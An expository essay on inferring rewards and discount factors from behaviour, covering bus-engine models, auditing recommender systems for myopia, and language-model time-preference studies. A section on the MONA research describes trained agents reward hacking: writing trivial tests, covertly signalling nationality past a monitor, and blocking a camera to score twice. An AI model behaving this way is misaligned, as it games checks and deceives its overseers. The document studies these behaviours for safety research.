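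The remedy fails if the two environments are too alike in their effects, a condition that *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains in terms of shaping. If a potential in the first environment changes the reward in the same way as another potential in the second, neither policy can reveal the change. This happens, for example, when the probability of each next state is the same for every action.

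According to Rawat and Rust, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) gives conditions under which a learned reward produces correct behaviour in a new environment even though the reward is not fully identified. Later work found that these conditions are not enough when data are limited, because the error also depends on how much the training environments differ.

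### What access the remedy requires

Unlike a bus manager's discount factor, a program's can be set by its developer, usually as a number in the training code. Changing that number has no effect on a trained network, so the developer has to train the agent again with the original reward. Anyone who can do this can probably look up the reward instead of inferring it.

The remedy would be more useful to an outside auditor who receives the policies from two training runs but not the reward. The auditor would have to trust the developer about the discount factor in each run and about whether both runs used the same reward. Both policies would also have to be close to optimal, because the formulas treat any shortfall in training as a preference.

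Changing the environment requires less access, since a tester can do it without modifying the training code. But the agent must then adapt to the new transition probabilities, either by further training or by planning with a correct model of them. Many trained agents apply a fixed policy, so after the lubricant change they would keep replacing engines at the same rates as before.

An analyst who assumed that this agent had adapted would wrongly infer that its reward was the logarithm of its choice probabilities, up to a constant, because no other reward makes those rates optimal both before and after the change. The analyst would conclude that the agent gains nothing from starting a month with a new engine, even if the developer had trained it on a reward that made new engines valuable.

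### When the discount factor is unknown or wrong

Suppose the analyst no longer knows the discount factor and assumes 0.5 for an agent trained at 0.9, but correctly assumes that replacing has a payoff of zero. The fitted payoffs are then those of the moderately patient bus manager. They reproduce the policy perfectly, so the fit doesn't reveal that the discount factor is wrong. But the analyst would predict that the lubricant raises the replacement rate for old engines to 54.6%, when the true figure is 64.2%.

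In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) try to learn the reward and the discount factors together. They assume that several experts share one reward but have different, unknown discount factors. Their example is intensive care, where some doctors take patients off ventilators sooner than others. They interpret an early attempt to remove the ventilator as a sign of a low discount factor. But a doctor might also try early because they view the risks differently, which would violate the assumption of a shared reward.

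Standard methods did not extend easily to this problem. One of them sometimes assigned the same discount factor to experts who behaved differently. Yao and colleagues corrected this by finding the states where the experts' policies can be told apart, then choosing the reward and discount factors that maximise the smallest difference in value in those states. They searched over the discount factors with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to choose the next one, because the computation needed to check a full grid grows exponentially with the number of experts.

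For experts with logit choice probabilities, they show that under wrong discount factors, either no reward fits all the experts or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may not be the true one. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit. They conclude that the reward and the discount factors are both identifiable in many applications. Rawat and Rust state in their survey that experts with different planning horizons identify both, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

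Yao and colleagues also benefit from assuming that rewards depend only on the state. If payoffs can differ between actions, their result fails for the two-state engine, however many agents the analyst observes. For example, the agent without the trade-in has two policies, trained at discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Discount factors of 0.62 and 0.25 fit these policies equally well if the payoff from keeping is 3.20 for a new engine and 1.00 for an old one. Each further agent adds one useful equation but also one unknown discount factor. This engine is an unusually bad case, because keeping it has the same effect on the future in both states. In larger problems, each agent usually adds several equations.

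### Restrictions on rewards

With only one policy, the analyst has to restrict the reward instead. Computer scientists often assume that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. Cao and colleagues show that data can refute this assumption, and the engine data do. If keeping and replacing had the same payoff in each state, the log odds of keeping would be the same for new and old engines, β[V(old) − V(new)]. They are 2.20 for new engines and 0 for old ones.

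The assumption can be valuable where it holds. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs. One method had learned a reward that was mixed up with the robot's original way of moving, and it failed completely. Another method separated the reward from a shaping term, and the robot learned a new way to crawl using that reward. The proof that this separation works requires predictable transitions and a reward that depends only on the state.

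Other recent work in machine learning uses the econometric solution. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) first proves that the two fields use the same model, then presents Magnac and Thesmar's theorem. An earlier paper by Kang and two colleagues, *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, develops a method that fits rewards with neural networks and does not need an estimate of the transition probabilities. The method still requires the analyst to know the payoff of one action in every state.

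*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) allows a wider class of normalisations. For example, the analyst could assume that the payoffs of keeping and replacing an engine average zero in each state. The payoff from replacing an old engine is then 1.10 higher than from replacing a new one, and the predicted replacement rate for old engines after retraining at β = 0.5 is 45.7%, compared with 36.7% when replacement payoffs are set to zero. The wider choice is convenient, but the analyst still needs a reason to choose one normalisation over another.

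Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) of people who read online fiction in instalments. The study assumes that a reader who gives up on a story gets a payoff of zero from then on. This is plausible if the reader's alternatives do not depend on the story, but less plausible if readers who stop after a cliffhanger keep wondering what happened.

### Rewards of agents that do not discount exponentially

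Present bias adds a further problem, even if the analyst knows exactly how the agent discounts. Skalse and Abate study general forms of discounting, including hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t periods away is weighted by 1/(1 + kt). They conclude that the behaviour of such agents does not generally contain enough information about the reward to identify the best policy.

They illustrate changing plans with a gym membership. A person first decides whether to buy it, then whether to exercise, and enjoys the benefits one period after exercising. Going home at any point pays zero. Suppose that k is 1, so the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and that the person is naive. Skalse and Abate's payoffs are in the first column, and the second column gives another set that explains the same choices:

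| | Skalse and Abate's payoffs | Alternative payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −3 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 4 |
| Value of buying, at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, once at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Value of exercising later, at the start | 2 | −0.17 |

With either set of payoffs, the person buys the membership and then tends to go home, with the same log odds at each step. With the first set, the person buys it intending to exercise, while with the second, the person enjoys buying it and never plans to exercise.

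This could not happen with exponential discounting, because the value at the start of exercising later would be β times its value at the gym, and its value at the gym is −1 in both columns. With hyperbolic discounting, the best plan at the start includes exercise in the first column but not in the second. A contract that forced the person to exercise would therefore be welcome at the start in the first case and unwelcome in the second, and we cannot tell from the observed choices which case applies.

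## Recommender systems and tests for myopia

An outside auditor of a recommender system usually sees only a log of what the system showed and how people responded. The auditor cannot retrain the system with another discount factor, the remedy that worked for the engine agent. But auditors have good reason to ask how much weight a recommender gives to future outcomes. A recommender can get more clicks next month by changing what its users like, and it benefits from doing so only if it gives some weight to next month.

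### Two explanations of one feed

Suppose a video app decides each week whether to fill a user's feed with short clips or tutorials. Each user is either a regular or an occasional visitor, and regulars click 5 more times a week. Both kinds of user click 1 fewer time in a week of tutorials than in a week of clips. But 80% of users are regulars in the week after tutorials, compared with 50% after clips, whichever kind they were before. In the logged data, the app chooses tutorials for 58.7% of users of each kind, so the log odds of tutorials are 0.35.

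One explanation is that the app maximises clicks with a β of 0.9 a week. Tutorials lose 1 click now, but they raise the chance of having a regular next week by 30 percentage points, and a regular is worth 5 clicks more. If each click is worth 1 unit of payoff, then

log odds = −1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 5 = −1 + 1.35 = 0.35

Another explanation is that β is 0 and the payoff of showing tutorials already contains a bonus of 1.35, which is a forecast of what the return visits will bring:

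log odds = (−1 + 1.35) + 0 = 0.35

The two explanations fit the log equally well, as Manski's result about myopic matches implies. The log doesn't show what the payoff is. An auditor who already knew that the payoff was only clicks could calculate from the log that β is 0.9, because a myopic app with that payoff would show tutorials to only 26.9% of users.

Some real recommenders fit the second explanation. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) describes one at Meta that chooses which advertisement to show. The original system picked the advertisement with the highest score, which was the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted chance of an immediate conversion, such as a purchase. The researchers trained a second model to forecast each user's conversions over about two weeks and added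 this forecast to the score. The system still picks the advertisement with the highest score. In a six-week trial, the weekly number of conversions rose by 4% to 10%. The system's log would fit either a myopic chooser whose payoff includes the forecast or a chooser that looks ahead.

### Three meanings of myopia

In machine learning, "myopic" can describe the discount factor that the developer sets in training, a training signal that contains no foresight, or behaviour that ignores later consequences. For example, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, call it a myopic objective to predict the next item a user will choose, which is a comment on the training signal. Here is how the three can differ:

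| Feed | Discount factor in training | Foresight in the training signal | Behaviour allows for next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises clicks over many weeks | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Maximises this week's clicks plus a forecast | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Maximises this week's clicks only | 0 | No | Usually not |

The log is direct evidence only of behaviour. The last row includes "usually" because some training methods produce behaviour that accounts for the future even though neither the discount factor nor the signal does.

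### One-step training with a far-sighted overseer

Some researchers combine a discount factor of 0 with a far-sighted signal on purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not have wanted. An agent that gains nothing from later rewards has no incentive to set up such a plan. To keep the agent useful, an overseer adds an approval payment to each step's reward, based on how much the step seems to improve the agent's prospects. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In the notation of the economic model, β is 0 and

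u_a(x) = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The Google DeepMind researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little of the problem. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training reinforced writing tests that made the second step easier. The ordinarily trained model learned to write trivial tests and earned more reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

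In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from its own summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hint at nationality by varying how favourably it described the same finances. It scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and its penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score barely changed.

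The third experiment was a grid game in which the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera first can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the published data for one version. The ordinarily trained agent cheated 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

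The MONA agent steers a box towards the hole as if it were planning, but the foresight comes from the overseer's approval. An auditor watching the agent might well wrongly infer a high discount factor.

The safety benefit depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the quality of the copy's decision as the approval. The model again learned to signal nationality, even though its discount factor was still 0. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, in rough order of safety. In the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves steps that would help. In the least safe, the overseer waits for the episode to end and rewards the result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

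If the video company fits its forecast to users' actual return visits, its feed is close to the unsafe end of this list. The forecast would reward anything that brings people back, including things that nobody at the company understands or would approve of, so a discount factor of 0 would be little reassurance.

Heath tested a more realistic overseer by replacing the perfect approval signal with a learned one. Heath observed no cheating, but the best agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, so the agents had probably not learned enough to cheat either.

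Farquhar and colleagues also warn that their method removes an incentive but does not guarantee that the behaviour it encourages will stop. A model may have learned long-range behaviour elsewhere, much as language models trained to predict one word at a time still write coherent paragraphs.

### Looking ahead with a discount factor of zero

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had earlier built a simple test of whether training with a discount factor of 0 produces myopic behaviour. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its payoff also depends on its own previous choice, which it cannot see:

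| Previous choice | Payoff of defecting now | Payoff of cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current payoff by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, much as tutorials lose a click this week and bring more later. Cooperating is worthwhile for any β above 0.5, but an agent with a β of 0 should always defect. The researchers wrote the payoffs themselves, so they don't face the auditor's problem. If an agent mostly cooperates, they know that a higher immediate payoff isn't the reason.

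They tried several training methods, all with a discount factor of 0:

| Training method | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, a standard method that makes rewarded actions more likely | Almost always defects |
| REINFORCE within population-based training | Often cooperates if the population is large and copying is frequent |
| REINFORCE with an outer loop that maximises total reward over several rounds | Can learn to cooperate |
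| Q-learning from a special starting point | Mostly cooperates in 10 of 30 runs |

Population-based training runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner adjusts only to its current payoff. But a learner that cooperated in the previous round earns more now, so the copying step tends to favour cooperators. The outer loop in the third row has a similar effect, but only if it adds up payoffs from more than one round.

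Q-learning cooperated for a different reason. The agent keeps an average payoff for each action and usually repeats its last choice. It therefore cooperates mostly just after cooperating, when the payoff is 0, and defects mostly just after defecting, when the payoff is −0.5, so defecting can look no better than cooperating. The agent cooperated only when the researchers gave it a made-up record of a bad result from defecting and started it in the state that follows cooperation. Otherwise it always learned to defect.

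None of the cooperating learners gave any weight to later payoffs, so behaviour that looks patient is weak evidence about the discount factor. Q-learning also produced different behaviour across runs with the same settings. Even a million logged decisions from one trained recommender come from a single training run, and another run might produce different behaviour.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. They trained it only to predict which article the current user would click. Showing an article always increased that type of user's interest in the topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. When the two methods were compared at equal accuracy,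 population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less drift below it.

The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so it cannot show how much real feeds change people. It does show that a training method can increase the drift without changing the recommender's stated objective. To counter this, they rotated learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefits another. The rotation mostly worked in the two-action test but not in the recommender simulation, where the users had come to differ between copies.

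### Auditing the feed with an announced change

In the bus example, patient managers responded to a subsidy announced a month ahead and myopic managers did not. With the company's cooperation, an auditor could try something similar on the video feed:

1. Pick a group of users at random and enter in the system's data that a daily limit on videos will apply to them from next Monday. Make no such entry for a second random group.
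2. Before the limit starts, compare how often the feed shows tutorials to each group.
3. Apply the limit and measure its effect on clicks. Suppose that a regular is now worth only 3 more clicks a week than an occasional visitor, instead of 5.
4. Divide the difference between the groups' log odds by the fall in next week's gain from tutorials, which is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 clicks.

If the feed maximises clicks with a β of 0.9, its log odds of showing a tutorial to users in the first group fall by 0.54, and it shows tutorials to 45.3% of them. If β is 0.5, it shows tutorials to 51.2%. About 270 users in the first group would be enough to distinguish these two values of β, given a large comparison group. Xu and colleagues had 40 million users in each group of their trial, so sample size should not be the obstacle it was for the bus company.

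The audit can still give the wrong answer. All four of these feeds show tutorials to 58.7% of users before the announcement:

| Feed | True β | Tutorials after the announcement | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises clicks and takes the announcement into account | 0.9 | 45.3% | 0.9 |
| Maximises clicks but does not take the announcement into account | 0.9 | 58.7% | 0 |
| Payoff contains a forecast that allows for the limit | 0 | 45.3% | 0.9 |
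| Payoff contains a fixed bonus for tutorials | 0 | 58.7% | 0 |

The second feed's estimate is wrong because the announcement never affected its choices. A bus manager can read a memo, but a trained recommender can respond only to inputs it has learned to use. Meta's system learned its forecasts from past conversions, so a new database entry about next Monday would probably not change its choices. The auditor could easily mistake this lack of response for myopia.

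A better signal would be one already present in the system's training data, such as the date when a free trial ends. If many users leave on that date, a feed optimized partly for later clicks should show trial users fewer tutorials in their last week. The auditor must then assume that people in the last week of a trial click like everyone else, which may be false if they are hurrying to finish a series.

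The audit also requires this week's payoff to stay the same. Suppose users hear about the limit and binge on clips while they can, so that showing tutorials reduces this week's clicks by 1.3 instead of 1. The feed with a fixed bonus would then show fewer tutorials, and the auditor would estimate a β of 0.5 even though the system ignores the future. Keeping the announcement from users avoids this problem.

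The third feed is harder to test. When the limit enters the data, its clicks this week stay the same, but its payoff changes because it includes a forecast that falls from 1.35 to 0.81. The exclusion restriction therefore holds for clicks but not for the payoff. To distinguish this feed from the first, the auditor would have to withhold the announcement from the forecasting model while giving it to the rest of the system, and anyone with that much access could read the code instead.

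The distinction doesn't always matter. Both feeds act on effects a week away, and that may be all a regulator worried about what the app does to its users needs to know. An auditor with the concern behind MONA also has to find out how the company produces the forecast.

### Users and models that change during the audit

The calculation also assumes that tutorials raise the chance of having a regular next week by 30 percentage points throughout. But users may tire of tutorials. Suppose the effect falls to 20 points during the audit and the feed, retrained on their responses, adjusts. Even if the feed had not responded to the announcement, an auditor who compared this week with last week, without a second group, would see the log odds fall by 0.45 and would estimate β at 0.75.

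The second group removes this error because its users tire of tutorials too. But the auditor still needs an up-to-date estimate of the effect of tutorials. With a true β of 0.9 and an effect of 20 points, the announcement lowers the log odds by 0.36. Dividing that by the old figure of 0.6 gives an estimate of 0.6 for β. If the auditor measures the new effect but the feed still relies on the old one, the estimate is 1.35, which is impossible. The auditor needs to know what the system has learned about its users, which may no longer be true.

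The random groups also have to be independent of each other, but users under the limit may send fewer videos to friends in the other group. Xu and colleagues assume no such network effects in their model. A company that retrains one model on data from both groups may also carry what it learns about one group over to the other.

When a recommender is retrained often, its log mixes choices made by different versions. Meta retrained its model every 12 hours, so a week's log could contain the choices of 14 versions. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) had to correct for a similar mixture when they trained a recommender for YouTube on data from several earlier versions. Hotz and Miller's inversion assumes a single set of choice probabilities, and an average over versions with different policies need not correspond to any one payoff and discount factor.

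Freezing the model for a week would solve this problem, but then the feed could not learn what an unfamiliar announcement meant. To teach it, the auditor would have to announce and apply several limits while the company kept retraining, which could take months. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, report that a new recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, took about 100 days to reach its full effect on how often people opened the app. In that time, both the users and the system's policy would probably change.

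### Published discount factors

Sometimes the auditor can look up the discount factor instead. Companies occasionally publish it, but the values are hard to compare because each applies to a different period. Two of the systems with published values ran on live platforms, while Matveev and colleagues tested theirs only on recorded data from a music service.

| System | Period | Discount factor | Weight on a reward a week away |
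|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisements | Day | About 0.8 | 0.21 |
| Kuaishou videos | Visit to the app | 0.95 | 0.95 for someone who visits weekly, 0.17 for someone who visits five times a day |
| Music recommendations | Track | 0.9 within a session | None once the session ends |

The Kuaishou system looks the most patient, but for frequent visitors it puts less weight on next week than Meta's does. It is designed to make people return sooner, and when it succeeds, the period over which the discount factor applies gets shorter.

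A published discount factor of 0 does not necessarily mean that a recommender system ignores the future. Cai and colleagues compared discount factors of 0 and 0.9 in a simulation of a simplified version of their system. Users took an average of 2.00 days to return with a factor of 0 and 1.96 days with a factor of 0.9. The system does not discount within a visit, and its payoff includes the time until the next visit. With a discount factor of 0, it therefore still optimizes for the user's return and ignores only what happens after that.

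The discount factor also doesn't show how much the forecast counts. In Xu and colleagues' final score, the forecast has a weight of 0.96 and the original score a weight of 0.04, but the two are on different scales, and the researchers chose the weights so that the forecast would contribute less than 8% of the total. A published setting may also be out of date. The discount factor of 0.8 comes from a data window of 15 days, and the researchers were already trying to extend the window to as much as 60 days, which by the same rule would give about 0.95.

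Large recommenders usually have several stages. A first model selects candidates from the whole catalogue, and a second ranks them. A published figure may describe only one of these stages. Matveev and colleagues say that companies typically train the first model on immediate responses, so a far-sighted ranking model may be limited to candidates selected by a myopic one. The use of reinforcement learning does not show that a system looks ahead, either. According to Matveev and colleagues, some deployed systems, such as OneRec, use it mainly to make recommendations agree with a ranking model's scores.

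Companies also choose which version of a recommender to keep. Cai and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.95 because it outperformed other values in their system, and they judged the new recommender partly by how many users came back. This selection resembles the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. If a company trained many versions with a discount factor of 0 and kept whichever retained the most users, that version could still behave as if it had been trained to value rewards a month away.

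## Language models and choices between sooner and later rewards

An auditor can question a language model directly, instead of only watching its behavior as with a recommender. Economists and psychologists have long measured people's patience by offering them a smaller reward soon or a larger one later, and since 2023 researchers have done the same with language models. The experimenter sets the amounts and dates, which removes some of the difficulties that arose with bus engines and solar panels. But the experimenter still doesn't know how much the chooser values the money, and with a language model it is also unclear who is supposed to receive it.

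### From an indifference point to a discount rate

Suppose an experimenter offers a model $1,000 now or a larger sum in a year, and raises the larger sum until the model switches to it. If the switch comes at $1,500, that is the model's indifference point. Writing u for the value of a sum of money,

u(1,000) = βu(1,500)

If value is proportional to the amount, β is 1,000/1,500, or 0.67, which corresponds to a discount rate of 50% a year. But extra money usually matters less to people who already have plenty. If the value of money is curved in this way, $1,500 is worth less than one and a half times as much as $1,000, and a more patient chooser would switch at the same point:

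| Value of x dollars | β | Discount rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.67 | 50% |
| Square root of x | 0.82 | 22% |
| ln(1 + x/100) | 0.86 | 16% |
| ln(1 + x/10,000) | 0.68 | 47% |

The last two rows describe choosers who already have $100 and $10,000 to spend. Nobody knows which figure would suit a language model.

If every option is a single payment, asking about more amounts and delays does not identify the discount factor. Squaring all the discounted values, or taking their square roots, leaves their order unchanged, so if one discount factor and one way of valuing money fit the choices, infinitely many other pairs do too.

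### Offering the same reward on different dates

The Flemish solar study had to assume that a household's liking for panels stayed the same when the subsidy changed. An experimenter can build a similar exclusion restriction into the questions by changing only the date of a reward. Suppose the model is indifferent between $100 now and two payments of $100, one after a year and another after two. If v is the value of $100, then

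v = βv + β²v

The unknown v cancels, so β is 0.62 no matter how curved the value of money is. This assumes that the chooser would spend each payment when it arrives.

Changing the dates can also show whether the discount factor is constant. For example, suppose three choosers all value money linearly. The first discounts exponentially at 10% a month. The second discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward t months away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.1t). The third follows a rule of thumb and wants an extra $100 for each month between the two payments.

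| Choice | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 now, or how much in 1 month? | $1,100 | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| $1,000 now, or how much in 12 months? | $3,138 | $2,200 | $2,200 |
| $1,000 in 12 months, or how much in 13? | $1,100 | $1,045 | $1,100 |

If the sooner payment is always immediate, the hyperbolic chooser and the rule-of-thumb chooser give the same answers at every delay. Their answers differ only when the experimenter delays both payments by a year.

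*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. An experimenter can compare a model's answer with its choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. The question comes from a well-known review of research on human discounting, so a model's training data may have included both the question and the usual human answers.

The restriction fails if changing the date of a reward changes something besides the delay. A language model may treat a promise of money in ten years as less likely to be kept than a promise of money sooner. Its answers would then look impatient for the same reason that mistrustful Flemish households did.

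### From very impatient to very patient answers

In an early study, *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023, published in *Marketing Science* in 2024), Goli and Singh told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer as survey participants paid in tokens. The models could choose 1,000 tokens in a month or a larger amount one to 36 months after that. The larger amount grew with the delay, at annual rates from 5% to 200%. The researchers asked in 22 languages and, for each combination of language, delay and rate, collected 100 answers from GPT-3.5 and 10 from GPT-4.

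GPT-3.5 took the later reward 22% of the time, but hardly more often at an interest rate of 200% than at 5%, so no discount rate can explain its answers. GPT-4 responded to the interest rate, but took the later reward only 16% of the time. For questions in English about US dollars, GPT-4's estimated discount rate was 119% a year, while comparable studies of people found rates of 4% to 30%.

These estimates assume that value is linear in the amount of money. In the formula Goli and Singh used, the odds of choosing the later reward depend on the ratio of the two discounted values, raised to a power that represents noise. If value is instead the square root of the amount, doubling that power and lowering the discount rate to 48% gives exactly the same choice probabilities. If value is the cube root, the rate is 30%, which is the top of the human range, although the human estimates would also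 fall if the value people place on money were equally curved.

*LLM economicus?* (2024) also reported impatience in language models. Every model it tested discounted later rewards more steeply than people do. It fitted hyperbolic curves to the models' answers in 217 settings, with amounts up to $1,000 and delays from a month to 50 years.

More recent models look patient on a standard questionnaire. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gave several models the Kirby questionnaire, which has 27 choices between money today and more money later. The answers are used to estimate a daily hyperbolic discount rate, k. The human comparison group had a k of about 0.013, so $100 in 30 days was worth about $72 to them today. A Claude model, a Gemini model and the small open model Qwen3-8B all had a k of 0.0016, which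 makes the same $100 worth $95 today. The even smaller Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025.

The change in results since 2023 doesn't establish that language models have become more patient, because the questions changed as well. The same researchers showed how much that can matter by varying the later amount in the 27 questions, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where each Qwen model switched. For Qwen3-4B, the median k was 0.018 and the mean 0.076, seven and 30 times the questionnaire's figure. For Qwen3-8B, they found a switching point in only 8 of the 27 questions. Depending on the method, Qwen3-4B appears either several times more patient than people or somewhat less patient.

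### Exponential or hyperbolic

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether exponential or hyperbolic curves better describe how language models discount future money. They offered models $1,000 now or between 0.5 and 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months, and found the delayed amount that each model valued the same as $1,000 now. For GPT-4o, the hyperbolic curve fitted closely and the exponential one poorly. The hyperbolic curve tended to fit more generally capable models better, although the main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

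The method assumes that utility is linear in money, but diminishing marginal utility cannot explain the hyperbolic indifference points. An exponential discounter would produce them only if each extra dollar were worth more than the last.

The rule of thumb is a more serious alternative explanation. Adding a fixed amount for each month of waiting is simple interest, which produces exactly the hyperbolic curve when the sooner payment is always immediate, as it was here. A model might well use simple interest when it has to answer with a single letter and can't write out its steps. Delaying both payments by the same amount would have distinguished this rule from hyperbolic discounting.

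Mazeika and colleagues infer from the hyperbolic shape that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape alone doesn't show this. A hyperbolic curve falls more slowly at long delays than an exponential one that starts at the same rate, but if the discount parameter k is large, it leaves very little weight on a reward five years away.

### Order, wording and persona

Before fitting any curve, an analyst can check whether a model gives the same answer when the options change places. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this with 30 models and 960 prompts each. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. With linear value, taking even the $100,000 implies a discount rate below about 18% a year. Here is how often some of the models took the later sum when the prompt set no deadline:

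| Model | Sooner option listed first | Later option listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly picked whichever option was presented second. Averaged over both orders, it took the later sum 62% of the time, which could be mistaken for a moderate preference for waiting. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 preferred the later sum in either order.

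GPT-4's choices also varied by language. It took the later reward 29% of the time in Malay and 5% in Russian. Asking it to reason step by step raised its overall share of later choices from 16% to 34.5%. The same request made Qwen3-4B choose the later reward less often, and it turned down $620 in a week for $31 today. In one instance, Qwen3-4B gave nearly the same argument for taking $47 immediately whether the later sum was $924 or $925, but it took the $47 in only one of the two cases.

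A chooser with stable preferences should take the later reward more often as the premium rises and less often as the delay grows. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the fitted choices of most language models, including several that reason before answering, did not follow this pattern.

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models eight choices involving about 20 cents. They instructed the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented and compared the implied discount factors, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to using the full range. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini were also more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in a national disaster. Being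 told that it lived in Iran, Europe or the United States made no difference for any model.

A large response to such instructions shows that a model can follow them, but it is little evidence of what the model would choose without them. If two sentences in the prompt can move the estimated discount factor from one end of the scale to the other, the estimate reflects the prompt as much as the model.

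### Whose reward the model is choosing

The analyst also has to know whose payoff is at stake. In Goli and Singh's study, the language models played survey participants. GPT sometimes responded that an AI language model has no preferences, so the researchers replaced its first reply with one agreeing to take part. Their estimates therefore describe the answers a model gives after it has apparently agreed to the role.

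In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) had a user ask Qwen3-32B whether to take money now or more money later. On average, over delays from an hour to ten years, the model recommended waiting once the later sum was about 2.7 times the immediate one. The user would get the money, so the result measures the model's advice, which need not reflect any time preference of its own.

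Even when a prompt offers the reward to the model, the model receives nothing, because it has no account to pay into and, in most tests, the conversation ends with its answer. The question then resembles asking people how they would spend a lottery prize, although people know what money does for them.

Perhaps the model simply reproduces what people have written. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* asked GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports that framing also shifts models' choices between sooner and later rewards in ways that resemble its effect on people.

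But GPT-4 was far less patient than people on the Kirby questionnaire, and later models were far more patient, so models do not just repeat the average human answer. They may reproduce different kinds of text depending on the prompt. Rios-Sialer and colleagues told the Qwen models to answer as heroin-dependent patients, who discount about twice as steeply as other people. Answering directly, both models became more impatient, by a factor of about 1.6. When Qwen3-8B reasoned first, however, its answers resembled recovery advice more than the behaviour of the patients in the original study. It chose to wait in 22 of the 27 questions, often explaining that patience would help with recovery, and even waited 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately.

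### The case that consistent answers reveal a preference

In a dynamic choice model, a preference is only a payoff and discount factor that account for the choices. Rust modelled Zurcher's decisions to replace bus engines without needing to know how he felt about them. If a language model weighs delays the same way regardless of wording, order or language, a discount factor summarises its behaviour as well as it would a person's. This holds even though the pattern came from human writing, because people also pick up their attitudes to saving from others.

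Some of the evidence fits this view. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's preferences among several hundred outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a change in national policy, stayed much the same across seven languages and different labels and phrasings. They were also stable when the question came in the middle of a long software task. The largest models gave circular preferences less than 1% of the time.

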